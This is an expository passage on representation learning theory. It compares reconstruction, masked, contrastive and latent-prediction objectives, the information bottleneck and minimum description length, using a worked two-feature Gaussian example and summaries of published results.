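Contrastive: ½‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + log E_χ exp(−½‖f(x) − f(χ)‖²)

Latent prediction: ½‖g(f(x)) − f(x′)‖², where training treats f(x′) as a constant

In reconstruction, g is a decoder that outputs pixels, and x is usually the unaltered image. The contrastive loss shown here, InfoNCE, makes the representations of two views of the same image more similar and those of different images less similar. In latent prediction, g predicts one view's representation from the other's. Contrastive learning and latent prediction are joint-embedding methods, which compare representations instead of pixels.

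One invented example illustrates all three. Every image has two independent features, a useful one that describes the object and an irrelevant one that describes the background. Across images, the object feature has variance a = 1 and the background feature has variance a = 4. Augmentation adds noise of variance c = 0.1 to the object feature and c = 12 to the background feature. The features and noise are Gaussian, and the encoders are linear.

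### Reconstruction follows variance

Without augmentation, a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit keeps the background, because its variance is larger. Whether this matters for real images depends on where their useful features lie. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, computed the principal components of a set of photographs and projected every image onto either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance components. They then trained a ResNet9 classifier on the projected images. On TinyImagenet, the top components, with 90% of the pixel variance, gave 45% test accuracy. The bottom components, with only 20% of the variance, gave 55%. (The two sets overlap, so their shares add up to more than 100%.)

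The gap was wider for images with fine-grained classes, high resolution or complicated backgrounds. For images without a background, the high-variance components were also useful for classification. The experiment measured what a classifier can learn from filtered pixels, not what an autoencoder's hidden layer contains. Balestriero and LeCun studied autoencoders directly by tracking the networks' reconstructions during training. The networks learned the high-variance components first and the low-variance ones much later, as the two-layer theory in the previous section predicts.

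They also trained pairs of ResNet34 autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one network in each pair. The two networks could reach the same reconstruction error on both training and test images while their classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The reconstruction loss is therefore nearly flat along some changes to the network that greatly affect how well a probe can decode the class. Along these directions, something other than the reconstruction loss must largely determine what the network keeps.

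### Noise and masks

Corrupting the input changes the ranking of features only if the corruption treats them differently. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved the linear case exactly. When the corruption adds independent noise of variance c to a feature of variance a, the network keeps the features with the largest values of

a²/(a + c)

If c is the same for every feature, this score still rises with a, so the order doesn't change. This explains why, as Balestriero and LeCun proved, equal Gaussian noise on every pixel doesn't help a linear autoencoder learn features for classification. In the running example the noise is very unequal, but the background still scores slightly higher, at 1 against 0.91.

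Masking works differently because it stops a pixel from helping to predict itself. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, studied a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the pixels, r a direction of unit length in weight space, and p the probability of hiding each pixel. Near zero weights, the loss falls along r in proportion to

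Plain reconstruction: rᵀΣr

Masked reconstruction: p(1 − p) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

Masking removes the diagonal of Σ, which holds each pixel's own variance, and leaves the covariances between pixels. Suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, while a third, independent pixel has variance 4. With plain reconstruction, the third pixel scores 4 and the shared signal of the first two scores 1.8. With masking, the third pixel scores 0 and the shared signal scores 0.8. Changing only the objective therefore changes the curvature at zero, which changes the feature the network keeps. This directly supports the claim that curvature selects features, at least in a model this simple.

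Medina Moreira and colleagues study inputs that contain one shared feature and independent noise whose strength varies between coordinates. They prove that, under certain conditions on the noise, masked training partly recovers the feature once there are enough examples per input dimension, while plain reconstruction fails at any fixed number of examples per dimension. The predicted advantage of masked training disappears if all coordinates are equally noisy.

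*From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, a 2025 analysis, similarly finds that linear masked autoencoders select features that occur redundantly across image patches, while plain linear autoencoders select features that explain the most variance. On CIFAR-10, hiding more of the image made each reconstructed pixel depend on a wider area of the input. However, Balestriero and LeCun found that the best patch size varied between data sets, and that for some simple images most forms of masking made the useful features harder to recover.

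### Contrastive learning near zero weights

For contrastive learning, *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* expands the loss around zero weights. Take a linear encoder that gives a feature weight w. Two views of the same image differ only by augmentation noise, so the term that pulls them together contributes +cw² on average. Views of different images differ in both the feature and the noise, so to second order the term that pushes them apart contributes −(a + c)w². Adding these gives

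L ≈ cw² − (a + c)w² = −aw²

The augmentation noise cancels, leaving a curvature of −2a at zero. Every feature that varies across images can therefore grow from small weights, and plain InfoNCE keeps them all if the representation has enough dimensions.

Small changes to the loss prevent this cancellation. To model SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* uses a version of the loss that leaves the matching view out of the comparison set. In that version, a feature collapses (its weight goes to zero) when c/N ≥ a, where N is the number of data points. In the example, this would require N to be 3 or less, so it would not happen with a dataset of realistic size. Adding a weight penalty γw² changes the condition to c/N + γ ≥ a. With γ = 2 and a large N, the network drops the object and keeps the background because the object has the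 smaller variance in the data, even though augmentation disturbs the object far less.

Another option is to multiply the term that pushes images apart by a factor β. The same expansion gives

L ≈ −[βa − (1 − β)c]w²

so a feature collapses when (1 − β)c ≥ βa. (The published formula has no β in front of a, which appears to be a slip.) At β = ½ the condition is simply c ≥ a, which removes the background and keeps the object. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* also tests this loss on data with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. Augmenting the irrelevant feature strongly enough to make it collapse improved a regression trained on the representation, while equal noise on both eventually removed the relevant feature too and made the regression worse.

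The expansion around zero determines whether a feature survives, but not how much of the representation it will occupy. For Gaussian features, a linear encoder and many comparison images, the contrastive loss has an exact solution. If q = w² and s = a + c, each feature contributes

qc − ½ log(1 + qs) − ½ qs/(1 + qs)

and minimizing this over q gives the final weights. The table also includes an early stage of training, at time t = 1 (the number of steps times a very small step size), starting from weights of 0.001.

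| | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature at zero | −2 | −8 |
| Share of variance at t = 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Final squared weight | 4.88 | 0.013 |
| Final share of variance | 99% | 1% |

The shares are for unaltered images. The background grows first because its curvature at zero is four times the object's, but it levels off at a small weight, and the object overtakes it at about t = 2.7. Features therefore appear in steps, in order of initial curvature, while their final shares depend on the ratio of a to c. In this example, ranking the features by initial curvature gives the reverse of their ranking by final share.

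With only one hidden unit, the same loss is lowest when the network keeps the feature with the smallest c/a, which is the object. The loss initially falls more steeply along the background direction, but a network that follows it reaches a saddle and then moves toward the object direction. This is a simple case of feature suppression, where a contrastive network omits one feature because another identifies matching views better. The omitted feature may still be needed for a later task, such as recognizing backgrounds in this example.

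### Dimensional collapse

Dimensional collapse occurs when a representation uses fewer dimensions than the layer has available. According to *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, Jing and colleagues (2021) used a linearized account of training to attribute collapse to competition between the strength of features and the strength of augmentation. In its own analysis of the loss landscape, the paper finds that this competition alone cannot cause collapse in the setting Jing and colleagues studied, because the augmentation terms cancel. It finds that a weight penalty, a changed weighting of the loss or normalization of the representation can cause collapse.

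Normalization, which fixes the length of the representation, makes collapse depend on each feature's strength relative to the others. A sufficiently strong augmentation can then always remove a feature. The same analysis includes a test of whether deep networks behave similarly, in which a ResNet18 and a vision transformer were trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and their last layers were rescaled. Stronger augmentation changed whether zero was a stable point, as the linear theory predicts. Because only the last layer varied, the test shows that the loss landscapes are similar but doesn't establish which image features the earlier layers had lost.

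### Predicting in latent space

Latent prediction fails if the encoder maps every image to the same vector, because the prediction is then perfect but the representation is useless. One way to discourage this is a stop-gradient, which treats f(x′) as a constant during each update. *LeJEPA* (2025) lists two other common safeguards, comparing different images and forcing the dimensions of the representation to be uncorrelated. It argues that existing methods have weaknesses, such as being sensitive to training settings and using criteria that even a degenerate representation can satisfy.

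*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) compares latent prediction with masked reconstruction in linear networks. JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a family of latent-prediction models. Each feature has a covariance λ between the two views and a regression coefficient ρ, which is λ divided by the feature's variance in the first view. For two noisy views of the same image, λ = a and ρ = a/(a + c). In the running example, the object has λ = 1 and ρ = 0.91, and the background has λ = 4 and ρ = 0.25.

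Let w be the weight that an encoder with L layers gives a feature. Starting from small, balanced weights, with a single-layer decoder or predictor, training follows

Latent prediction: dw/dt = λw^(3 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

Reconstruction: dw/dt = λw^(2 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

The two equations differ only in the growth term, which has one extra power of w for latent prediction. In reconstruction, the target is the input, which has a fixed size. In latent prediction, the target is the encoder's own output, so a feature with a small weight also has a small target and therefore a smaller growth term. Setting the right-hand sides to zero gives final weights of ρ^L for latent prediction and ρ^(L/(L+1)) for reconstruction.

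| Encoder layers | Latent prediction: object | Latent prediction: background | Reconstruction: object | Reconstruction: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.016 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

Latent prediction suppresses features that are hard to predict from another view, even if they have high variance, and a deeper encoder suppresses them more. Without noise, the suppressed background can still be decoded.

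The objective can also change the order in which features are learned. Littwin and colleagues simulated features whose ρ fell as their λ rose. Reconstruction learned the features with high λ first, while latent prediction reversed the order. But the reversal depends on the size of the initial weights. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), which applies the theory to brain recordings, restates the formula for learning times under latent prediction. The largest term depends only on λ. Among features with equal λ, the advantage of a higher ρ is proportional to ε^(1/L), where ε is the initial weight and L is the number of layers. With three layers and ε = 0.001, this factor is 0.1, and it goes to zero as ε does. The difference in final weights doesn't depend on ε.

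These results are hard to explain using the Hessian. Because of the stop-gradient, the updates do not follow the gradient of any fixed loss, so there is no single loss landscape whose curvature could explain them. When the weights are near zero, the updates are at least quadratic in the weights, even for a one-layer encoder, so a linear expansion around zero is zero for every feature and cannot distinguish the object from the background. The objective still selects features, but through the training dynamics.

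### Joint embedding against reconstruction

Van Assel and colleagues compare the two families when the representation has room for only some of the features. Their joint-embedding model minimizes the average squared difference between the representations of two views, under the constraint that the dimensions of the representation are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It keeps the features with the largest values of

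a/(a + c)

so the variance of a feature matters only relative to the augmentation noise. With one dimension available, this model keeps the object, whose score is 0.91 against 0.25, while reconstruction keeps the background.

Here the network discards the feature with high curvature, which reverses the usual association between high curvature and importance. The constrained loss for one feature is 2cw². If we rescale the weights so that every feature has variance 1 across views, the curvature is 4c/(a + c), or 0.36 for the object and 3 for the background. The network keeps the object because the loss curves least along it, so high curvature marks a kept feature only for some objectives.

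The scores also determine how much noise the augmentation must add to the irrelevant feature. Reconstruction keeps the object over the background only if the noise added to the background has a variance above 13.6, while a variance of 0.4 is enough for joint embedding. If the background's own variance were only 0.25, reconstruction would keep the object without any noise on the background, while joint embedding would still need noise with a variance of at least 0.025. With one useful feature, joint embedding needs less noise on the irrelevant feature than reconstruction does if the irrelevant feature's variance is larger than the useful one's, and more if it is smaller.

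Van Assel and colleagues prove that more data cannot make up for badly chosen augmentations in either family. But a linear supervised model learns to ignore irrelevant noise given enough examples, because the labels indicate which variations don't matter. Experiments with linear models on handwritten digits with added noise agreed with these predictions.

They then tested deep networks on images from 100 ImageNet classes, corrupted with pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur at five levels of severity. They measured how much a linear probe's accuracy fell from the mildest level to the most severe.

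| Method | Objective | Encoder | Average relative drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Reconstruction | Vision transformer | 25.1% |
| BYOL | Joint embedding | ResNet | 12.4% |
| DINO | Joint embedding | Vision transformer | 10.5% |

The comparison between MAE and DINO is the more informative because both use vision transformers. But they differ in their augmentations as well as their losses, so the result supports the theory without isolating the loss as the cause.

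### What the objectives leave unconstrained

An objective can require representations to be well spread out but do little to constrain how the encoder responds to a small change in an image. The Jacobian J of the representation with respect to the input pixels describes that response. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, analyse which parts of J each loss affects directly. A small input change δ moves the representation by about Jδ. If such changes have covariance D, the resulting changes in the representation have covariance of about JDJᵀ.

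| Objective | What it constrains in J, according to Chung and Kim |
|---|---|
| Barlow Twins, VICReg (penalize correlated dimensions) | Correlations between the responses of different dimensions |
| CLIP (matches images with captions) | Responses along the directions of the text representations |
| DINO (matches a teacher network's outputs) | Responses along the directions the output layer reads |
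| MAE (reconstructs hidden patches) | Enough response to allow reconstruction, but not the relative strengths of different directions |
| Supervised classification | Responses that distinguish the classes |

To first order, the losses leave the rest of J largely unconstrained. The argument has a gap for Barlow Twins, because Chung and Kim replace the covariance between two views' representations with JDJᵀ, but if the two views' augmentations are independent, their contribution to that covariance averages to zero. The argument is sounder for VICReg, which penalizes correlations within each set of views.

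The experiments covered 26 pretrained image encoders. In the main task, an encoder had to match a picture of simple shapes to another with the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours. This tests binding, which means representing where each shape is, not just which shapes are present. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. Chung and Kim also measured the effective rank of J, calculated from its leading singular values σᵢ as (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ². With the 32 probe directions they used, this ranges from 1, if the encoder responds to only one direction of change, to 32, if it responds equally to all 32.

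Effective rank correlated with binding accuracy at r = 0.69, while measures of how evenly the representations spread out over a data set correlated at only 0.02 to 0.11. Barlow Twins and VICReg had the highest binding accuracy, at 44.6% and 43.6%, and the CLIP models scored between 12.6% and 13.8%. On noise images, every encoder had a lower effective rank after training than with random weights. Training had therefore concentrated the encoders' responses in fewer directions, but this does not show that any information could no longer be decoded.

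Architecture may explain part of the correlation. The three best encoders were the only ResNet-50 networks in the study. The third best, SwAV, had the highest effective rank, although its clustering objective does not penalize correlated dimensions. The correlation held after controlling separately for representation size and parameter count, but neither control separates ResNets from transformers. Across 13 CLIP models tested on natural images, effective rank again correlated at 0.69 with the ability to choose the right caption over a subtly wrong one. Those models share an objective but differ in training data and size, so the objective cannot be the only influence on J.

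In the binding test, Chung and Kim compared representations by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and did not train probes. An encoder that failed the test may still contain the shapes' positions in a form that a trained decoder could read. They accept this limit and do not claim that the information is absent.

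## The information bottleneck view

Self-supervised objectives determine which features a representation keeps indirectly, through augmentations or the size of a reconstruction error. The information bottleneck explicitly defines a good representation as one that keeps whatever helps predict a target and discards everything else.

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) begin with lossy compression, where someone must decide which losses matter. A transcript of a spoken sentence takes far fewer bits than the recording and preserves the words, but it loses the speaker's voice. That loss doesn't matter for speech recognition, but it makes the transcript useless for identifying the speaker. They propose using a second variable, such as the transcript or the speaker's name, to define which information in the first variable, here the recording, is relevant.

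For a neural network, let X be the input, Y the target and Z the representation. An encoder gives each input x a probability distribution p(z|x) over representations. The best encoder minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the target is worth. At β = 0 the encoder ignores the input, and as β grows it keeps finer detail. The use of mutual information here originally rested on intuition, according to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), and a connection to a standard coding problem came later.

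Tishby and colleagues show that the best encoder satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The right-hand side depends on the input x only through p(y|x), the target probabilities given x. Two inputs with the same target probabilities therefore get the same distribution over representations, so no decoder can tell them apart.

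Suppose an image has two independent binary features, shape and background, each a fair coin flip, and the target is the shape. A representation that copies both features contains 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the target. A representation that keeps only the shape contains 1 bit about each. The shape is a minimal sufficient statistic because it preserves all the information about the target with as few bits about the input as possible. Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) points out, so the information bottleneck objective trades information about the target against information about the input.

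Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, apply this to the layers of a network. Later layers cannot regain what earlier ones have lost, a rule called the data-processing inequality, so

I(X;Y) ≥ I(h₁;Y) ≥ I(h₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the layers and Ŷ is the prediction. They sketch a hypothetical network's layers as points on the information plane. The horizontal axis gives the bits about the input that a layer keeps, and the vertical axis gives the bits about the target that it has lost. Later layers can only move left or up. In a good network they move left, losing bits about the input, with as little movement up as possible. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to think that existing training algorithms reach the best possible trade-off, though they expected the layers of a trained network to move towards it.

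### Gaussian features enter one at a time

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solve the problem exactly when the input and target are jointly Gaussian. Take one feature x with variance 1, and let λ be the share of that variance that the target leaves unexplained. The encoder multiplies the feature by a weight w and adds independent noise of variance 1. Then

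I(X;Z) = ½ log(1 + w²)

I(Z;Y) = ½ log[(1 + w²)/(1 + λw²)]

For small w, the objective is approximately ½[1 − β(1 − λ)]w². Its curvature at w = 0 is 1 − β(1 − λ), which turns negative when

β > 1/(1 − λ)

Below this threshold the best weight is zero. Above it, setting the derivative to zero gives

w² = [β(1 − λ) − 1]/λ

When there are several independent features, each paired with its own part of the target, their terms are summed and each feature has its own threshold. The table shows three such features at β = 4.

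| Unexplained share λ | Threshold for β | Curvature at zero | Final w² | Bits about the input | Bits about the target (available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | −2.2 | 11 | 1.79 | 0.95 (1.16) |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.0 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.29 (0.50) |
| 0.9 | 10 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.08) |

The encoder keeps two features and drops the third, which could contribute at most 0.08 bits about the target. Because the noise has variance 1, a linear decoder could recover 11/12 of the first feature's variance and 2/3 of the second's. The objective doesn't determine how much of the representation's variance each feature accounts for, because stretching one dimension together with its noise leaves every mutual information unchanged.

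Chechik and colleagues also plot the objective for an encoder that combines two inputs into one number, with λ = 0.95, which puts the threshold at β = 20. The surface has a single minimum at zero when β = 15, but two mirror-image minima away from zero when β = 100, like the loss of the two-layer linear network above its own threshold.

If inputs and targets all have variance 1, a feature's strength s in that network is its correlation with the target, so s² = 1 − λ. The network keeps a feature when s is greater than the penalty α, while the bottleneck keeps it when s² is greater than 1/β. The three features have strengths of 0.89, 0.71 and 0.32, so a penalty of 0.5 and a β of 4 both keep the first two. On data like this, we cannot tell from the surviving features whether the network was limiting the information it kept or the size of its weights.

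The two accounts respond differently to a change of units. Multiplying the targets by ten multiplies every s by ten, so the penalized network then keeps all three features. The bottleneck thresholds and λ stay the same. The bottleneck also selects the right input in the earlier regression example, where the low-variance input that determined the target has λ = 0 and a threshold of 1, while the useless high-variance input has λ = 1 and never enters.

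The target can also be a second view of the same image. In the previous section's example, the squared correlation between the two views is 0.83 for the object and 0.06 for the background, which gives thresholds of 1.2 and 16. Like joint embedding, the bottleneck therefore encodes the object long before the background, even though the background has four times the variance.

*Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2023) replaces mutual information with other measures of dependence, based on Rényi and Jeffreys divergences, and also finds exact solutions for Gaussian data.

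### The thresholds are curvature conditions on the encoder

Outside the Gaussian case, the encoder is a whole set of probabilities p(z|x) and not a single weight. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, start from the trivial encoder, which gives every input the same distribution over representations. They then change its probabilities slightly, by amounts that depend on the input through some function h(x). The first-order change in the objective is always zero. The second-order change, called the second variation, plays the part of curvature. It is negative for some perturbation when

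β > Var[h(X)] / Var[E(h(X)|Y)]

for some function h. The right-hand side is one over the share of h's variance that the target explains. This is the Gaussian threshold 1/(1 − λ) again, except that λ now belongs to whichever function of the input, linear or not, the target explains best.

Suppose two equally common classes don't overlap, and each label is flipped with probability 0.2. Let h be +1 for one true class and −1 for the other. Its variance is 1 and its average given the observed label is ±0.6, so the threshold is 1/0.6², or about 2.8. Wu and colleagues trained networks to separate handwritten zeros from ones with this much label noise, using a trainable approximation to the objective, and found no learning below β = 3.25. Limited capacity may explain part of the gap, because encoders with 128 hidden units per layer started learning at a higher β than those with 512. On CIFAR-10 with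 20% label noise, the predicted threshold was much closer to the observed one (1.0483 versus 1.048).

Negative curvature at the trivial encoder proves that a better encoder exists, but even when the curvature is positive, a very different encoder may have a lower objective. Wu and colleagues show that the true threshold can lie below the one calculated from curvature. The curvature test failed in the same way for the three-layer linear network.

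Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, extend the test to later features. As β rises, the encoder that was optimal at a lower value eventually changes from a minimum to a saddle point. Moving along the direction of negative curvature then adds the function of the input that correlates most with the target, given what the representation already contains. They conjecture that a problem with C classes has at most C − 1 such transitions.

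In an example with three inputs and three labels, the formula located both transitions exactly. With four classes of handwritten digits and different amounts of label noise in each, the networks learned the classes in order of increasing noise, as predicted. The first two predicted transitions closely matched the points where the networks began to learn individual classes, but they began to learn the noisiest class earlier than predicted. On CIFAR-10, the method predicted nine transitions. Many coincided with visible jumps, though the method seemed to miss some of the later ones. Wu and Fischer suggest that the mismatches arose because they trained the networks on an approximation of the exact objective.

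This is the curvature of the bottleneck objective with respect to the encoder's probabilities, not the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights. Two sets of weights that produce the same encoder have the same bottleneck thresholds, even if the training loss is sharp around one and flat around the other.

Wu and Fischer do give a version for an encoder with weights θ. For a small weight change d, the curvature stays nonnegative as long as β is at most the smallest value of

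dᵀ(F_Z|X − F_Z)d / dᵀ(F_Z|Y − F_Z)d

Each F is a Fisher information matrix, computed from the probability of the representation given the input, given the target, or given neither. The Fisher matrix that approximates the loss Hessian uses label probabilities instead. In an ordinary network the hidden layer has no noise, so the distributions in this formula collapse to single points and the matrices are not defined. A flat weight direction in such a network is therefore not evidence that an information bottleneck removed a feature.

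### A version that networks can train on

Computing mutual information for images is usually impractical. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replace both terms of the objective with bounds. A decoder network q(y|z) predicts the target from the representation. Since no decoder can do better on average than the true probabilities p(y|z), its accuracy gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y). For the other term they pick a fixed distribution r(z), such as a standard Gaussian, and measure how far each input's distribution over representations is from it. The average distance is an upper bound on I(X;Z). Training then minimizes the average of

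−log q(y|z) + (1/β) D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. (Alemi and colleagues use the symbol β for what is 1/β here.) The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension, then adds random noise of that size. With a standard Gaussian as the reference, each dimension costs

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 contains only noise and adds nothing to the bound. The bound can overestimate the information in dimensions that the network does use. For example, if a balanced binary feature sets μ to +2 or −2 and σ is 1, the bound is 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, although a binary feature can carry at most 1 bit.

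On handwritten digits, the method reached a test error of 1.13% at 1/β = 0.001, against 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.34% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The error rose sharply above roughly 1/β = 0.01, because the representation no longer had the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. The best results came when the upper bound on I(X;Z) was between 10 and 100 bits. The bound may overstate the true value, but these results give no evidence that the best classifier keeps only the label.

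Alemi and colleagues also trained a version with a two-dimensional representation, which is easy to plot. At 1/β = 0.1 it still classified well, but the noise around each image overlapped with the noise around other images of the same digit, so an observer could tell which digit the network had seen but would have trouble telling which image. Networks do discard detail within classes, then, when the objective includes a compression term.

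### Networks without noise

In most networks the hidden layers are exact functions of the input, so I(X;Z) can be infinite if the input is continuous. Amjad and Geiger, and separately Saxe and others, raised this problem in 2018, according to *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018). By the Gaussian formula, a feature of variance 1 with noise of standard deviation τ carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/τ²) bits. Once τ is small, each halving adds about one bit, so the information grows without limit as the noise approaches zero.

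Treating the training set as the whole population keeps the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations finite, but leaves nothing to minimize. If 60,000 equally likely images all have different activations, the layer has log₂ 60,000, or about 15.9, bits of information about the input, whatever the weights are. The number falls only if two images have exactly the same activations.

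The usual reply is to add noise or round the activations to a fixed precision, as Kolchinsky and colleagues recommend. The number of bits then depends on the size of the activations relative to the noise. Multiplying all activations by ten under fixed noise increases I(X;Z), even though the network computes the same function once the next layer divides by ten. Chechik and colleagues regard this sensitivity to scale as an advantage for systems such as nerve cells, which are noisy and have a limited range of responses. In the variational bottleneck, too, the noise is part of the network and limits what later layers receive. But if an analyst adds noise only to take a measurement, the number of bits may fall because the activations have shrunk, even if the network itself has lost no information.

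### Labels that the input determines

Kolchinsky and colleagues raise a different problem, which remains even when every mutual information is finite. If each input has exactly one correct label, I(Z;Y) cannot exceed either I(X;Z) or the entropy of the labels, which is 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes. The best trade-off curve, which gives the most bits about the target for each number of bits about the input, follows the lower of these two limits. It rises with slope 1 until the representation has 3.3 bits about both the input and the target, and then it is flat.

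For every finite β above 1, the best representation is at the corner, where it contains the label and nothing else, so varying β no longer adds features one by one. At β = 1, all points on the rising part of the curve are equally good, as are all points on the flat part when only prediction counts. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates this as a theorem. The theorem agrees with Wu and colleagues' result that the learning threshold is exactly 1 when the input determines the class. The orderly sequence of transitions on digits and photographs appeared in data with added label noise.

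Some of the optimal representations are also uninteresting. An encoder that outputs the correct label with probability 0.5 and a constant otherwise lies on the best curve, but it is a random mixture of two trivial encoders. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that a representation can be optimal in this sense without being useful. They also show that the layers of an accurate classifier can differ in how much they compress but not in how well they predict, because every layer must keep the information about the label.

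Kolchinsky and colleagues propose another objective that can trace the entire curve, but it does not remove the trivial mixtures, which lie on the curve itself. Most training sets contain each image only once, with one label, so the label is a function of the image in the training data even when the image's real label is ambiguous. If the labels depart slightly from being a function of the image, the same problems still hold approximately.

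### Training without a compression term

Ordinary classifiers minimize cross-entropy, which rewards information about the label but does not penalize information about the input. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that this amounts to dropping the compression term, or setting β to infinity. Two networks can have the same loss even if one keeps only the label and the other carries the whole image to its last hidden layer. Any compression must come from something other than the loss, such as the architecture, a weight penalty or the training algorithm. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples, favours compression by itself, but the supporting measurements are disputed.

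Tishby and Zaslavsky argue instead that a network needs compression to generalize, meaning to perform well on new examples. With n training examples and C classes, the information about the target that a representation appears to have in the training data can exceed the true amount by something of order

C × 2^I(X;Z) / √n

With ten classes, 60,000 examples and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound is about 0.4 for a representation that carries 3.3 bits about the input. Each additional bit doubles the bound, so at 10 bits it is about 42, which is useless because the labels contain only 3.3 bits in total.

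An upper bound on generalization error can guarantee that a compressed representation generalizes, but it leaves open whether an uncompressed one does. Some researchers have concluded from such a bound that compression is necessary for generalization, which the bound cannot establish. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove bounds that tighten as hidden layers carry less unnecessary information. They describe reducing this information as one way to control generalization error, though neither the only way nor a necessary one. In many of their experiments, across several architectures, the error also correlated with the amount of unnecessary information.

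Their bound is roughly proportional to

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n]

where I(X;Z|Y) is the information about the input that remains once the label is known. This grows far more slowly than the earlier bound. With 60,000 examples, and again without constants, going from 10 unnecessary bits to 100 raises it only from 0.014 to 0.041.

*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) disputes that this rough form follows from the theorem. One quantity in the full bound grows roughly as 2 to the power of the representation's entropy given the label, so the exponential dependence may remain. The learning algorithm's behaviour can also change as n grows, so it is unsafe to treat the other terms as constants. The paper also repeats earlier criticisms of mutual information as a guide to generalization and bases its own guarantees on the description length of the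 representations instead.

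## The description-length view: flat directions as information not stored

The description-length view counts the bits needed to write down a network's weights, whereas the information bottleneck counts the bits about an input that a layer's activations carry. The description length can stay finite in a network without noise. It also depends directly on curvature, because a weight can be stored at low precision if a large error in it hardly changes the loss.

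The view rests on the principle of minimum description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit a trained network, followed by corrections to its predictions. More precise weights lengthen the description of the network but shorten the corrections, and the best network minimizes the total length of the message. Hinton and van Camp (1993) applied this principle to neural networks, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) used it to argue that flat minima are simple solutions.

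### How many bits a weight needs

If a weight with curvature c is off by δ, the loss rises by ½cδ². If the loss may rise by 0.005, δ can be as large as √(0.01/c). For a weight that can lie anywhere in a range of length 10, the sender divides the range into steps of width δ and sends the number of the step that contains the weight, which takes log₂(10/δ) bits.

| Curvature | Permitted error | Steps | Bits |
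|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |

Curvature enters only through its logarithm, so a weight with a hundredth of the curvature saves 3.3 bits. Below a curvature of 0.0001 a weight needs no bits, because no error within the range raises the loss by more than 0.005. (Rounding to the middle of a step would save one more bit on each weight in the table.)

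The number of training examples determines how large a rise is worth allowing. Let the loss be the average negative log-probability of the labels, and let a weight have a random error with standard deviation σ. Over n examples the error lengthens the corrections by ½ncσ² nats on average, while the cost of the weight falls as σ grows, in proportion to −ln σ. The total is smallest at

σ² = 1/(nc)

which raises the loss by 1/(2n) per example. The 0.005 in the table is the right allowance for 100 examples.

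The same calculation determines when a feature is worth storing. Suppose the flattest weight carries one feature and its best value is 1. Setting it to zero raises the loss by 0.005, which adds 0.7 bits to the corrections for 100 examples. This is much less than the 3.3 bits needed to store the weight, so the shortest message omits it. With 1,000 examples, omitting the weight adds 7.2 bits, while storing it takes 5.0 bits plus 0.7 bits for the remaining error, so the shortest message includes it. With more data, the shortest message therefore includes weaker features.

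### A general measure of information in the weights

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, turn this trade-off into a definition. They choose one distribution P over the weights before seeing the data and another, Q, afterwards. Training then minimizes

(average total loss for weights drawn from Q) + β D[Q ‖ P]

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β is the price of information. The information in the weights is the value of D at the minimum. At β = 1 the whole expression is the length of Hinton and van Camp's message. If P is very broad and Q is Gaussian, the best noise variance for a weight is β divided by the curvature of the total loss, which is the rule above with a price added.

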